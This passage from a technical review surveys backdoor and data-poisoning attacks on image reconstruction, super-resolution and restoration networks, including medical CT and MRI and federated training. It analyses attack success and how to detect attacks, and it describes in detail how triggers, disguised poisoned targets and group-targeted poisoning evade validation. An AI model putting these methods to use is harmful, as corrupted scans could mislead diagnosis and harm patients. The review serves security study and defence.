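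The team also trained the networks with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a pretrained network. The backdoor worked with this loss too, so it does not depend on squared error. The team tested only photographs and always added the trigger directly to the network's input. DPIR was designed as a plug-in component for larger reconstruction algorithms, but the team didn't test whether the backdoor survives when such an algorithm alternates the denoiser with data-consistency steps.

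*When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?* tested backdoors on reconstruction networks two years before *I2I Backdoor*, although the later paper describes itself as the first backdoor attack on image-to-image networks. The two studies also seem to disagree about how well heuristic attacks work. The 2022 abstract reports that they perform poorly, while in *I2I Backdoor* every fixed trigger on DPIR reproduced the target with an SSIM of at least 0.93. However, the I2I attacker had more control, and several of those backdoors seriously damaged clean images, which some researchers would count as poor performance.

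### Blur as the target in face restoration

*AS-FIBA* (2024), another attack that came before *I2I Backdoor*, disguises its effect as ordinary failure in networks that restore damaged photographs of faces. Song, Gao and colleagues argue that an unrelated picture in the output would give the attack away, so their backdoor target is a blurred version of the input. They make it by shrinking the input to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again, and a user would probably blame the blur on a bad photograph.

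A separate network generates the trigger by hiding a chosen picture in the face photograph. It learns to keep the change invisible while letting a decoder recover the hidden picture from the difference between the original and altered photographs. This training doesn't involve the restoration network, so the attacker can use the same generator against any victim. In terms of the earlier theory, the generator is trained to produce a pattern that a network can distinguish but a person can't.

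The attacker then trains the restoration network with 75% of the loss weight on clean photographs and 12.5% on triggered ones. The remaining 12.5% is on photographs that hide other pictures and have correct targets, which teaches the network to respond only to the chosen picture.

The learned trigger succeeded 81.7% of the time, averaged over six restoration networks and three test sets of real photographs. FIBA, a hand-made trigger that mixes the frequencies of a second picture into the photograph, averaged 77.9%. The difference comes entirely from one network, GPEN, which resisted most attacks. On the other five networks, the learned trigger averaged 93.2% and FIBA averaged 93.4%. On GPEN, the learned trigger succeeded 56% of the time on one test set, but only 16% and 0.1% on the other two.

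The learned trigger did improve concealment. It changed the low frequencies of the photographs by a mean squared error of 35.5, compared with 312.2 for FIBA. But clean behaviour was slightly worse, with 95.7% of clean outputs counting as normal restorations, compared with 99.2% for FIBA.

### Disguising the target in the training data

An attacker who controls training can keep the poisoned pairs private, but one who only supplies data has to publish them, and a photograph paired with a picture of a bug is easy to spot. *BadSR* addresses this problem for super-resolution. It assumes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset, knows nothing about the victim network and has no other influence on training. In the main experiments, 10% of the pairs are poisoned patches from DIV2K, a set of high-quality photographs, and the victim networks enlarge images fourfold.

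For each poisoned pair, the attacker makes a disguised target x′ that stays close to the true image x but resembles the full backdoor target b to a neural network:

minimise ‖f(x′) − f(b)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the set of features that a surrogate network extracts from an image, and ε limits the change. The surrogate is RRDBNet, the generator in ESRGAN. The disguise works because two images can have similar features even when their pixels differ greatly.

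When the attacker replaces targets outright, as in *I2I Backdoor*, their PSNR against the true images is 5.25 dB, so a typical pixel is off by 55% of the brightness range. The disguised targets score 28.97 dB, an error of 3.6%, and SSIM rises from 0.100 to 0.690. *BadSR* calls these images almost identical to the originals, but LIIF, one of the victim networks, reaches an SSIM of 0.822 on DIV2K when unpoisoned, so its output is structurally closer to the true image than the disguised target is. The disguised targets may go unnoticed in a quick look through the files, but not in a comparison with the original photographs.

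The disguise also limits the backdoor. For a triggered input, the output that minimises the paper's squared-error loss is the disguised target, which is the true image with a faint pattern on top. If the full target is as far from the true images as the I2I replacement, a 3.6% change can cover at most 0.036/0.55, or about 7%, of the distance to it. According to the paper, the network cannot produce the complete target, and the attack aims to add enough of the target's features to mislead software that later analyses the image.

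On LIIF, raising the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the attack success rate only from 85.7% to 88.9% and lowered the PSNR of the disguised targets to 19.83 dB. The study doesn't include the same attack with undisguised targets, so it doesn't show how much the disguise reduces the success rate.

### Choosing which images to poison

BadSR also optimises its trigger, a faint pattern that maximises the surrogate's reconstruction error, with penalties for visible changes. Unlike the I2I trigger, it is not optimised towards the backdoor target. The attacker computes a new pattern for each image, which takes about 71 seconds, so they would need the input in advance to use the backdoor. Such a pattern might also disturb an unpoisoned network, since it is essentially an evasion attack. *BadSR* reports a 0% success rate without a trigger, but gives no separate result for triggered inputs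 on an unpoisoned network.

The second part is sample selection. The attacker uses the size of each candidate pair's gradient to estimate how strongly that pair would change a network's weights, and a genetic algorithm searches for a set of pairs with large gradients. This step also uses a snapshot of a network instead of simulated training. The table shows the results for LIIF on DIV2K.

| Poisoning rate | Success, random pairs | Success, selected pairs | Clean SSIM, random | Clean SSIM, selected |
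|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.35% | 68.42% | 0.853 | 0.819 |
| 10% | 80.10% | 85.73% | 0.823 | 0.812 |
| 20% | 88.45% | 91.02% | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| 30% | 90.22% | 91.92% | 0.772 | 0.764 |

Selection helps most when there is little poison, adding 18 points at a 5% poisoning rate but less than 2 at 30%. Poisoning a selected 5% of pairs still did worse than poisoning a random 10%. Selection also requires choosing from the whole dataset, which a publisher can do but a hospital employee who can add only a few scans cannot.

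The clean scores in this table should be read with caution. LIIF scored 0.853 with 5% random poison, clearly above the 0.822 that the paper gives for the unpoisoned network. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the network, so the two figures may come from different test conditions.

The claim that the attacker needs access only to the training data raises the same doubt as in *BadRefSR*. The stated loss weights the average losses on clean and poisoned pairs separately, and the paper doesn't say whether these weights are 0.9 and 0.1, as they would be in ordinary training.

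### Where BadSR's gain comes from

BadSR compares its optimised trigger with six existing triggers by combining each of them with the disguised targets. On EDSR, a convolutional network, a plain patch succeeded on 87.35% of the DIV2K test images and the optimised trigger on 87.76%. On the city photographs of Urban100, the patch did slightly better, with 89.78% against 88.34%. Averaged over all five networks and three test sets, the optimised trigger beat the patch by 1.7 percentage points.

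That advantage is 3.8 points on ESRGAN and averages 1.1 points on the other four networks. ESRGAN is the only victim that shares the surrogate's design, so part of the small gain may depend on the attacker guessing the right network.

The sample-selection results make the trigger's contribution look smaller still. On LIIF with DIV2K, the patch reached 84.65%, while the optimised trigger reached 85.73% with selected pairs and 80.10% with random ones. The paper doesn't report which kind of pairs the patch attack used. Optimising the trigger gained 1.1 points if they were selected, but lost 4.6 points if they were random. Most of the attack's success therefore seems to come from the poisoned targets and, at low poisoning rates, from the choice of images. The optimised trigger's main benefit is that people are less likely to see it.

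The I2I trigger did worse than the patch in all 15 comparisons, although it was the most reliable trigger in its own study. On EDSR with DIV2K, for example, it reached 75.48%. This may be because the I2I attacker optimises the trigger on the victim network, while a BadSR attacker has only a surrogate. The disguised target may also matter, since the I2I method steers the output towards a complete replacement picture. *BadSR* doesn't describe how the trigger was adapted.

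All these backdoors did limited damage to clean images. On DIV2K, the patch lowered PSNR by about 0.4 dB and BadSR's trigger by 0.05 to 0.18 dB, compared with losses of around 1 dB or more in *BadRefSR*. Disguised targets should limit the damage, because if a network responds to a clean input as if it were triggered, its output moves towards an image that is nearly correct. But the losses were oddly uniform across all five networks, at 0.41 or 0.42 dB for the patch and 1.29 or 1.30 dB for the I2I trigger. Separately trained networks of such different designs would not normally give such similar results, so independent replication would be valuable.

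### What counts as success

BadSR counts an attack as successful when a separate classifier, ResNet-50, detects features of the target in the output. A positive result does not mean that the target picture appeared. The classifier was right on 92.42% of its own test images, so a half-point difference between two triggers is not meaningful.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid, 2026), the attacker trains a super-resolution network to make a later classifier mislabel one kind of object. The attack uses no trigger, and it counts as successful when the classifier gives the label the attacker wanted.

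| Study | Attacker's intended result | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | An unrelated photograph | Average PSNR and SSIM against that photograph |
| *I2I Backdoor* | A picture of a bug | Average SSIM against that picture |
| Yu and colleagues | A ruined image or an oversized file | Average PSNR or bits per pixel |
| Song and colleagues | A blurred version of the input | Share of outputs that LPIPS places closer to the blurred version than to a normal restoration |
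| *BadSR* | Features of an unrelated image | Share of outputs in which a classifier detects them |
| Duba-Sullivan and colleagues | A wrong label for one kind of object | Share of those objects that receive the chosen label |

The same output can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a triggered photograph comes out looking normal, with a faint pattern that ResNet-50 recognises. *BadSR* would count it as a complete success. It would fail under the I2I measure, with a score of around 0.1, roughly the SSIM between an ordinary photograph and the replacement picture. Comparing BadSR's 87.76% on EDSR with the I2I trigger's 0.999 on DPIR therefore does not show which attack is stronger.

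Success rates also depend on the threshold. Song and colleagues count an output only slightly closer to the blurred version the same as a fully blurred one. An average such as the patch's 0.499 on MPRNet needs no threshold but, as in *BadRefSR*, does not show the results for individual images. Comparing these attacks on medical scans would require scores for individual images, a threshold tied to a visible or diagnostic change, and results from an unpoisoned network on the same triggered inputs.

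## Attacks that pass through reconstruction to reach the diagnosis

Both radiologists and diagnostic software may read a reconstructed image, so an attacker can target the software's diagnosis instead of the image. The attacker can plant a backdoor in the reconstruction network, which then adds a faint pattern to triggered images that causes an untampered classifier to misread them. The attacker can also leave the reconstruction network unmodified, plant the backdoor in the classifier, and put the trigger in the raw measurements. The trigger must then survive reconstruction to reach the classifier.

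### A tampered network and a clean classifier

*I2I Backdoor* and *BadSR* both tested whether the output of their tampered networks fools ordinary classifiers. They used everyday photographs and counted any wrong label as a success.

For this test, the I2I attacker replaces the bug picture with the correct denoised photograph plus a faint pattern that misleads classifiers. The team computed the pattern on one classifier, ResNet152, and tried it on three others with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The classifiers mislabeled between 72.5% and 85.9% of triggered photographs. On untriggered photographs, accuracy was at most 1.4 points lower than with a clean denoiser. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the classifier. It stayed between 72.5% and 72.8% with ResNet50 for all five denoising networks, and was always above 80% with VGG19. The denoisers apparently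 all delivered the pattern about equally well.

BadSR's attacker, who only supplies data, fooled classifiers on 66.9% to 78.6% of photographs from CIFAR-10. Here success depended more on the tampered super-resolution network than on the classifier. For any one classifier, success varied by 8 to 9 points between networks, whereas the three classifiers differed by about 3 points at most on the same network. This is plausible because a data supplier cannot keep training a network until it reproduces the pattern. The loss of accuracy on untriggered photographs was also larger, at 1.4 to 4.3 points.

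Both teams also attacked object detectors, with success rates of 68% to 87% for I2I and 62% to 70% for BadSR. The I2I attacker aimed to make the detector report objects that were not there, which is the closest equivalent in these tests to a false finding on a scan.

Some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors. The classifiers mislabelled 11% to 17% of untriggered photographs from the BadSR networks, and denoising alone can change a label in the I2I test. Neither paper reports how often triggered photographs fool a classifier after passing through an unpoisoned network. The figures are also weak evidence about medical diagnosis. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, so a small change of any kind can produce a wrong label. A test for one disease has only one wrong answer for each patient, and an attacker will usually want a particular diagnosis.

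### LTGM: a trigger in the CT measurements

*Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead attacks a classifier that labels chest CT images as COVID-19 or normal. Filtered back-projection produces the images, so the reconstruction has no weights to poison. The attack, called the Learnable Trigger Generation Method (LTGM), comes from a different team than *BadRefSR* and has four steps.

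1. **Warm-up training.** The classifier trains on clean images until it has almost converged. Before that, its gradients would not show which pixels matter for the diagnosis.
2. **Gradient maps.** For each training scan k, the attacker computes how the reconstruction error changes with each pixel of the image. A heatmap Hₖ keeps the pixels where this gradient is at or above its median, scales them by the median and sets the rest to zero. A second map, Gₖ, records how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel.
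3. **Trigger formation.** The attacker multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, Tₖ = Hₖ × Gₖ, and adds up the results from all training scans to get a single trigger T.
4. **Backdoor training.** The attacker adds α·T to the measurements of some scans, where α sets the strength. The classifier then trains on the resulting images with the attacker's chosen label.

To use the backdoor later, the attacker adds the same α·T to a patient's measurements.

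The printed formula for the final trigger is probably a misprint. It adds up the heatmaps Hₖ instead of the products Tₖ described in the text, which would leave the diagnosis out of the trigger. The team sets α to one million, which makes sense for tiny gradients but not for heatmaps already scaled by their median. The attacker also computes both maps on image pixels but adds the trigger to the measurements, where rows and columns stand for beam angles and detector positions, and it is unclear how the trigger is converted from one domain to the other. The paper links to code that may settle both points.

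The heatmap may also fail at its intended purpose of finding the pixels that matter most for reconstruction. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the formula as printed selects the half of the image where filtered back-projection came out brightest relative to the true image.

### FIBA and the other baselines

The strongest competing trigger was FIBA, which Song and colleagues also used as a baseline in face restoration. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed it for finished medical images. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each spatial frequency, and phases, which largely determine where edges and shapes appear. The attacker mixes the amplitudes A of the scan with those of an unrelated photograph:

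A_new = (1 − m) · A_scan + m · A_photo

The mixing is limited to the lowest frequencies, in a central square that spans a fifth of the spectrum in each direction. With m at 0.15 or 0.20 and the phases unchanged, the anatomy stays in place and only the broad shading shifts slightly.

On skin photographs with a 10% poisoning rate, FIBA made a classifier choose the attacker's label 99.5% of the time. A plain white patch did equally well, so FIBA's advantage there was concealment. The backdoor was meant to respond only to amplitudes from the attacker's chosen photograph, but at first those from other photographs activated it 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adding correctly labeled training images containing other photographs' amplitudes.

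Yang and colleagues put all the triggers into the CT measurements and compared the reconstructed images.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | PSNR, triggered images | SSIM, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 99.83% | – | – | – |
| Patch | 99.54% | 98.13% | 16.17 dB | 0.618 |
| FIBA, amplitudes from a reconstructed image | 99.30% | 99.61% | 37.86 dB | 0.958 |
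| FIBA, amplitudes from measurements | 99.67% | 92.08% | 34.05 dB | 0.977 |
| LTGM without the heatmap | 99.76% | 100.00% | 5.31 dB | 0.047 |
| LTGM | 99.18% | 98.38% | 42.00 dB | 0.979 |

Every trigger activated the backdoor most of the time, and one version of FIBA did so slightly more often than LTGM. LTGM's advantage is image quality, which is hard to preserve in CT because filtered back-projection spreads each measurement along the path of its beam. The patch, a small bright square in the measurements, therefore becomes streaks across the whole image. At the patch's 16.17 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 16% of the brightness range, which a radiologist would notice at once.

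### Why the trigger survives reconstruction

Filtered back-projection is linear, so reconstructing the sum of a scan and a trigger gives the sum of their separate reconstructions:

R(y + α·T) = R(y) + α·R(T)

Before any clipping or rescaling, the trigger therefore adds the same faint picture to every patient's image. For the classifier, this is much like the blend trigger used in earlier heuristic attacks.

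Yang and colleagues tested five trigger strengths. The last column of this table is an estimate calculated from their PSNR figures.

| Strength α | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | PSNR | Typical pixel change caused by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.70% | 99.48% | 43.74 dB | 0.05% of range |
| 300,000 | 97.86% | 98.36% | 43.56 dB | 0.14% |
| 500,000 | 98.64% | 98.62% | 43.24 dB | 0.23% |
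| 700,000 | 98.64% | 98.93% | 42.80 dB | 0.32% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.38% | 99.18% | 42.00 dB | 0.46% |

Making the trigger ten times stronger lowers the PSNR by 1.74 dB. The drop would be 20 dB if the trigger were the only source of error, so the images must also contain an error that does not depend on the trigger. A constant error equivalent to 43.76 dB, plus a trigger error that grows with α², reproduces all five figures to within about 0.01 dB. This supports the linear explanation and means that the trigger is even fainter than one would infer from a PSNR of 42.00 dB.

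Tripling the weakest trigger raised the attack's success rate from 2.70% to 97.86%. This fits the one-scene example, where tripling the trigger's size multiplies the evidence for it by nine, and a classifier then converts the result to a discrete label. Above the threshold, more strength hardly affected success but improved accuracy on clean images, presumably because the classifier confused them with triggered ones less often. The team recommends a strength of one million. Half that strength gave slightly higher success and better images, but lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

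Linearity also casts doubt on the comparison between LTGM with and without the heatmap. The PSNR without the heatmap was only 5.31 dB, but making that trigger 100 times weaker would raise the PSNR by 40 dB and make the trigger about as faint as LTGM's. The team did not report whether the backdoor would still work at that strength. LTGM's better images may therefore come from a weaker trigger rather than from the heatmap.

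None of this shows that a trigger would survive a learned reconstruction network. A network trained on low-dose CT learns to remove faint patterns that aren't part of the anatomy, so it might erase the trigger. Because the network is nonlinear, it might instead change the trigger differently for each patient. MRI may be easier to attack in one respect, because a FIBA-style trigger would fall partly in the low frequencies that every scan keeps, but this is still a conjecture.

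### How far to trust the LTGM result

The 99.83% accuracy of the unpoisoned classifier is suspiciously high. The scans came from one imaging centre in Tehran and cover 160 people, 104 with COVID-19 and 56 without. Afshar, Rafiee and colleagues collected the scans and trained their own model in *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (2022). That model reached 90% accuracy on patients outside its training data, on a harder task that included a third group with other kinds of pneumonia. Four of the COVID-19 patients had no visible signs of the disease on their scans, and neither the model nor an experienced radiologist could identify them from the images alone.

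Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and the rest to testing. Images of the same person could therefore end up in both sets, and a classifier can score well by recognising the person instead of the disease. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* reports that splitting data this way raised accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points. Even with randomly assigned diagnoses, accuracy reached 95%, compared with 50% when the data were split by person. LTGM's trigger might still work on new patients because it adds the same pattern to every scan, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

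The paper doesn't give the poisoning rate or say which of the two diagnoses the attacker wanted. It also tests only one type of classifier, VGG. The conference's three reviewers scored the paper 1, 3 and 6 out of 6, and one asked for tests on another type, such as ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues promised to add ResNet tests, but the published version has none. Afshar and colleagues describe their data as CT scans, not raw detector readings, so the LTGM team probably simulated the measurements from finished images.

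Yang and colleagues argue that their attack is easier than earlier ones because the attacker only needs to reach the scanner or intercept its data, not reach the well-protected classifier. But, as with reconstruction networks, access to the scanner only lets the attacker add the trigger, and the classifier must also have been trained on poisoned scans. The attacker also needs a trained classifier to calculate the diagnosis map, and the team used the victim classifier itself instead of a surrogate.

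### Planted and erased lesions

These attacks all try to mislead software while leaving the image looking normal, so a radiologist who checks the scan could still catch the software's error. A false or missing lesion in the reconstruction would mislead the radiologist too. No published study seems to show poisoned training data causing a learned MRI or CT reconstruction network to add or remove a lesion. The abstract of *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?* mentions misdiagnosis as a risk of evasion attacks but reports no such result for poisoning.

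In the closest result, Buğday and colleagues made MRI networks add a white line to knee scans, but this was an evasion attack. Their method averages the error separately inside and outside the small region where the false detail should appear, so both count equally. A poisoner would find this harder, because ordinary training averages the error over the whole image and only an attacker who controls training could give the region more weight. A lesion the size of the patch in the earlier PSNR example makes up only 0.1% of the pixels. A network with limited training time might never learn such a small feature, although in theory its size does not matter, because squared error can be minimized independently at each pixel.

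Erasing lesions would probably be harder than adding one in a fixed place, because the network would have to find a real lesion wherever it occurred and replace it with plausible healthy tissue.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used a generative network to add and remove lung cancer in finished 3D CT scans, and fooled three expert radiologists and a diagnostic AI system. They also intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital's network during a covert security test. Their attack did not poison a reconstruction network. For an attacker who already has access to a hospital's network, editing finished scans this way is simpler than planting a backdoor.

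Poisoning can also remove a tumour from the software's results without removing it from the scan. Feng and colleagues attacked a network that outlines kidneys and tumours in CT images, using FIBA's trigger and a 30% poisoning rate. In triggered scans, the network labelled 71% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney. A patch trigger achieved 59% and a warping trigger 22%, although both had worked almost perfectly on the skin classifier. The team thinks these two triggers did worse here because they damage the local detail a network needs to label individual pixels. Reconstruction networks also depend on local detail, so a trigger's success against a classifier may be a poor guide to its success against them.

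Training data can cause false structures in reconstructed images even without an attacker. *Erase to Enhance* reports that combining training data from different organs can lead to hallucinations in MRI reconstruction. To exploit this effect in a backdoor attack, an attacker would still have to control which structure appeared and tie it to a trigger.

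## Poisoning that degrades reconstruction without a trigger

An attacker who only wants to degrade the reconstructed images can corrupt some of the training targets, without using a trigger. The choice of targets affects how much damage this does and whether a test would reveal it.

### How false targets shift the average

A network trained on squared error outputs the average of the targets that fit its input, so false targets do harm only if they move that average. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an attacker picks 5% of the targets at random and brightens every pixel in them by 0.2. Nothing in the inputs distinguishes the altered pairs, so every output becomes too bright by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A network with a PSNR of 33 dB before the attack has a mean squared error of about 0.0005. If its errors previously averaged zero, the bias adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the mean squared error, and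 the PSNR falls to about 32.2 dB.

If the same 5% of targets belong to patients whose scans the network can recognise, such as everyone scanned on one model of machine, the network can learn to reconstruct their scans differently. Their images come out too bright by the full 0.2 and score about 14 dB, while everyone else's stay at 33 dB. Membership in the group acts as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add a pattern to any scan.

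| Share of targets altered | Chosen at random: every image | One recognisable group: that group's images | One recognisable group: average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.0 dB | 13.9 dB | 32.8 dB |
| 5% | 32.2 dB | 13.9 dB | 32.0 dB |
| 10% | 30.5 dB | 13.9 dB | 31.1 dB |
| 20% | 26.8 dB | 13.9 dB | 29.2 dB |

Random poisoning is weak at low rates because the added error grows with the square of the rate. Poisoning a group harms its members by the same amount at every rate in the table, provided the network sees enough of them to learn the difference. A smaller group changes the average less, so the attack is harder to notice. The attacker must control most of the group's targets, because altering only half would halve the bias, and the group's images would score about 20 dB. An insider who supplies all the scans from one machine could come close to full control.

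The choice of loss matters when poisoning is random, but not when a whole group is poisoned. A network that minimises absolute error learns the median, which a few outlying targets barely move. If the plausible values of a pixel have a standard deviation of 0.022, the typical error of a 33 dB network, random poisoning at 5% shifts the median by about 0.0015. If every target in a group is poisoned, the group's median shifts by the full 0.2.

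Missing detail would be worse than a uniform change in brightness, which a radiologist could often correct by adjusting the display. If an attacker erased small lesions from a random 5% of the targets, the network would tend to show such lesions about 5% fainter. If the attacker instead erased them from one group's targets, the network could learn to erase them for that group.

Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack that reduces algorithmic fairness across a population, though its target was not a reconstruction network. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* notes that unbalanced training data can also make a model fail for under-served populations or rare conditions, so a developer who found that a model performed poorly for one group would not necessarily suspect an attack.

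### Noise that cancels out

Some corrupted targets do almost no harm. If the attacker brightened half of the altered targets by 0.2 and darkened the other half by the same amount, again at random, the average would not change. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) states the general rule that training with noisy targets gives the same result as training with clean ones, as long as the noisy targets for each input average to the clean target.

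Developers deliberately train networks on noisy targets. *Noise2Noise* (2018) compared ways of using 2,000 noisy pictures. The conventional way was to take 20 pictures of each of 100 scenes, use one as the input and average the other 19 into a clean target. Pairing the same pictures of each scene in every combination gave 38,000 training pairs and improved the result by several tenths of a decibel. Taking only two noisy pictures of each of 1,000 scenes improved it by several tenths more. *MRpro* (2025) trains on low-field MRI scans of 128 people, using one repetition of a scan as the input and another as the target.

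The rule requires the noise in the target to be independent of the noise in the input. Pairs made from a single scan, as in fastMRI, break this condition because the input and target share the noise in the recorded k-space lines. This may partly explain why *Robust multi-coil MRI reconstruction via self-supervised denoising* (2024) found that denoising the training data can improve reconstruction. Noise also never averages out completely in a finite training set. Even so, an attacker who adds independent, zero-mean noise to the targets does little damage.

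### One malicious hospital in four

The federated learning study by Raggio and colleagues gives the most detailed figures for untriggered poisoning of a medical image network. The network makes synthetic CT scans from brain MRI for radiotherapy planning, which is image translation, a task close to reconstruction but not the same.

Four centres with 79 patients between them trained the network together for 20 rounds. A fifth centre, with 23 patients, served only for testing. In each poisoning run, one of the four training centres was malicious, so the attacker was a quarter of the participants and held between 18% and 37% of the patients. The malicious centre replaced each of its MRI and CT volumes x with

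(1 − γ) · x + γ · n

where n is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the volume, and γ is 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

This noise is centred on the volume's mean instead of on the true value of each point, so it does not cancel out, and it pulls the average poisoned target towards that mean. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at −1,000 and water at 0. If a volume's mean were −600 HU and γ were 0.1, bone at 1,000 HU would have an average target of 840 HU.

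The table shows the mean absolute error in HU at the fifth centre. The server either averaged the centres' weights, as usual, or took the median of each weight.

| Malicious centre (share of patients) | Average, γ = 0.1 / 0.5 / 1 | Median, γ = 0.1 / 0.5 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 109 |
| A (19%) | 111 / 122 / 192 | 111 / 116 / 115 |
| B (18%) | 104 / 117 / 223 | 108 / 115 / 111 |
| C (27%) | 119 / 180 / 624 | 109 / 119 / 124 |
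| D (37%) | 121 / 207 / 787 | 109 / 114 / 131 |

With ordinary averaging, pure noise from either of the two larger centres, C and D, made the shared model unusable. Errors were even higher at some of the honest training centres. When C was malicious, the error at B rose from 119 to 842 HU, which is most of the difference between air and water. Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater damage from C and D to their larger share of the data.

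The model probably collapsed because federated training mixed in weights that had never learned the task. The malicious centre trains its copy of the model on noise alone, and the server then averages that copy's weights with the others. The averaging of targets does not explain a collapse on this scale, because pure noise looks nothing like a brain scan, so a flexible network trained on all the data in one place could learn a separate answer for noise and still handle real scans.

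The median prevented the collapse but did not remove all the damage. With pure noise from D, the error at C was still 127 HU, compared with 98 HU without poisoning. At γ = 0.1, taking the median helped at the fifth centre when C or D was malicious, but its advantage was inconsistent across all the centres. Raggio and colleagues suggest that such weak noise may look like the normal differences between scanners. Some of the differences are also too small to mean much, since the paper gives both 102 and 107 HU for an unpoisoned model at the fifth centre under ordinary averaging, and weak noise from B appeared to improve the model slightly.

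They also tested secure aggregation, which encrypts individual updates. It protected patients' privacy but does not stop poisoning. They describe it and the median as complementary but did not test them together, and a server that can read only the sum of the updates cannot calculate their median.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test on federated MRI or CT reconstruction, or on image restoration in microscopy, astronomy or remote sensing. The Karlsruhe figures may not apply to federated MRI reconstruction, because some of those systems share weights differently. For example, FedMRI and ACM-FedMRI, both listed in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging*, adapt part of the model to each hospital, which might limit how far a poisoned update spreads. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) addresses malicious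 participants, but its application appears to be Alzheimer's disease, not reconstruction.

*PatchPoison* (2026) covers a more distant task, building a three-dimensional model of a scene from many photographs. The attacker adds a faint patch to some photographs. In a test on synthetic scenes with limited training data, the average PSNR between the photographs and the model's rendered views fell from 33.0 dB without poisoning to 32.1 dB with 5% of the photographs poisoned, 29.7 dB with 10% and 22.5 dB with 25%. At 10%, the standard deviation between scenes was 7.9 dB, so the average probably combines scenes that failed badly with others that hardly changed. The software fits each model only to photographs of its own scene, so poisoned photographs do not affect other scenes as they would if they were used to train a reconstruction network.

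### Misleading data without an attacker

Ordinary processing of public MRI data can also mislead developers. Few databases offer raw k-space, so researchers often download finished images and compute artificial k-space from them. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by applying common processing steps to raw fastMRI scans.

The first step was zero-padding, which many scanners use to enlarge an image by surrounding the measured k-space with zeros before the inverse Fourier transform. When a researcher transforms the image back to k-space, the measured data sit in the centre of a larger grid. Undersampling masks usually sample the centre more densely, so they keep more of the measured data than their nominal rate implies. With padding that doubled each dimension, a mask that kept 17% of all points kept 24% or 38% of the measured ones, depending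 on how densely it sampled the centre. A researcher would report sixfold acceleration when the true figure was 4.1 or 2.6.

Padding makes a network look much better than it is. Shimron and colleagues trained and tested the unrolled network MoDL on knee images at fourfold acceleration, and padding cut its root-mean-square error by 38% to 41%. A 41% cut is equivalent to a gain of about 4.5 dB, more than Vo and Tachella gained on brain scans by replacing a clean-up network with an unrolled one.

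JPEG compression had a similar effect. In one example, the default setting lowered the network's measured error by 30% with no visible change in the image. With heavier compression, the images looked worse but the measured error kept falling, because the reference image had been compressed in the same way.

The harm appears when such a network receives unprocessed data. One trained on padded data did up to 47% worse on unpadded scans, and some fine details around the meniscus, a knee cartilage, were barely visible. All these experiments used simplified single-coil images without phase information, so the exact percentages may not apply to modern multi-coil reconstruction.

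Even k-space that looks fully sampled may be partly artificial. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, note that most clinical scans skip some lines and fill them in by combining signals from several coils. If a researcher later deletes exactly the lines that the scanner skipped, the same method can restore them perfectly, and the measured error may be zero. Their theory covers linear reconstruction methods, and they tested it on a simulated object of 32 × 32 pixels. An earlier study by the same team found that methods evaluated on filled-in data do worse on truly undersampled scans.

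### When anyone would notice

*Deferred Poisoning* (2024), a study of classifiers, describes ordinary degrading attacks as easy to detect because the model performs visibly badly on validation data. That holds only if the validation data are clean and the developer knows what score to expect. The fall from 33 to 32.2 dB in the example above would be obvious only when compared with the score of an unpoisoned network.

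Testing on data from the poisoned source can hide the more serious attack. With random poisoning, about 5% of the test images would score around 14 dB because the network's output disagrees with their false targets, and someone looking at individual scores would find them. With a poisoned group, the false test targets match the false outputs, so every image would score 33 dB. The JPEG error went unnoticed for the same reason. Testing on a small set of trusted scans avoids this problem, provided the set includes the affected group and the developer looks at that group's scores separately. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, consider it realistic for a developer to have a trusted set, since someone can often vouch for a few sources.

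Damage to small details can have little effect on image-quality scores, even when the reference images are clean. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that erasing a 100 mm³ stroke lesion, about 6 mm across, changes the PSNR of a whole brain by about 0.03 dB, assuming the squared error inside the lesion is 100 times the error elsewhere. They reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an image-quality score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data, though they treat this count as a minimum. None of the named datasets in those studies covers acute stroke or bleeding, so tests on them could not reveal an error confined to such patients.

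Raggio and colleagues warn that routine checks in radiotherapy mainly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible. A small, systematic error in Hounsfield units could pass those checks and enter the dose calculation.

New accelerated scans provide a better test than old full scans with lines of data deleted. *Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) reports that images from accelerated scans showed distortions and local contrast changes relative to full scans, and that tests with deleted lines made the methods look more accurate. Scanning the same patient both ways also gives the developer a reference that earlier poisoning has not altered.

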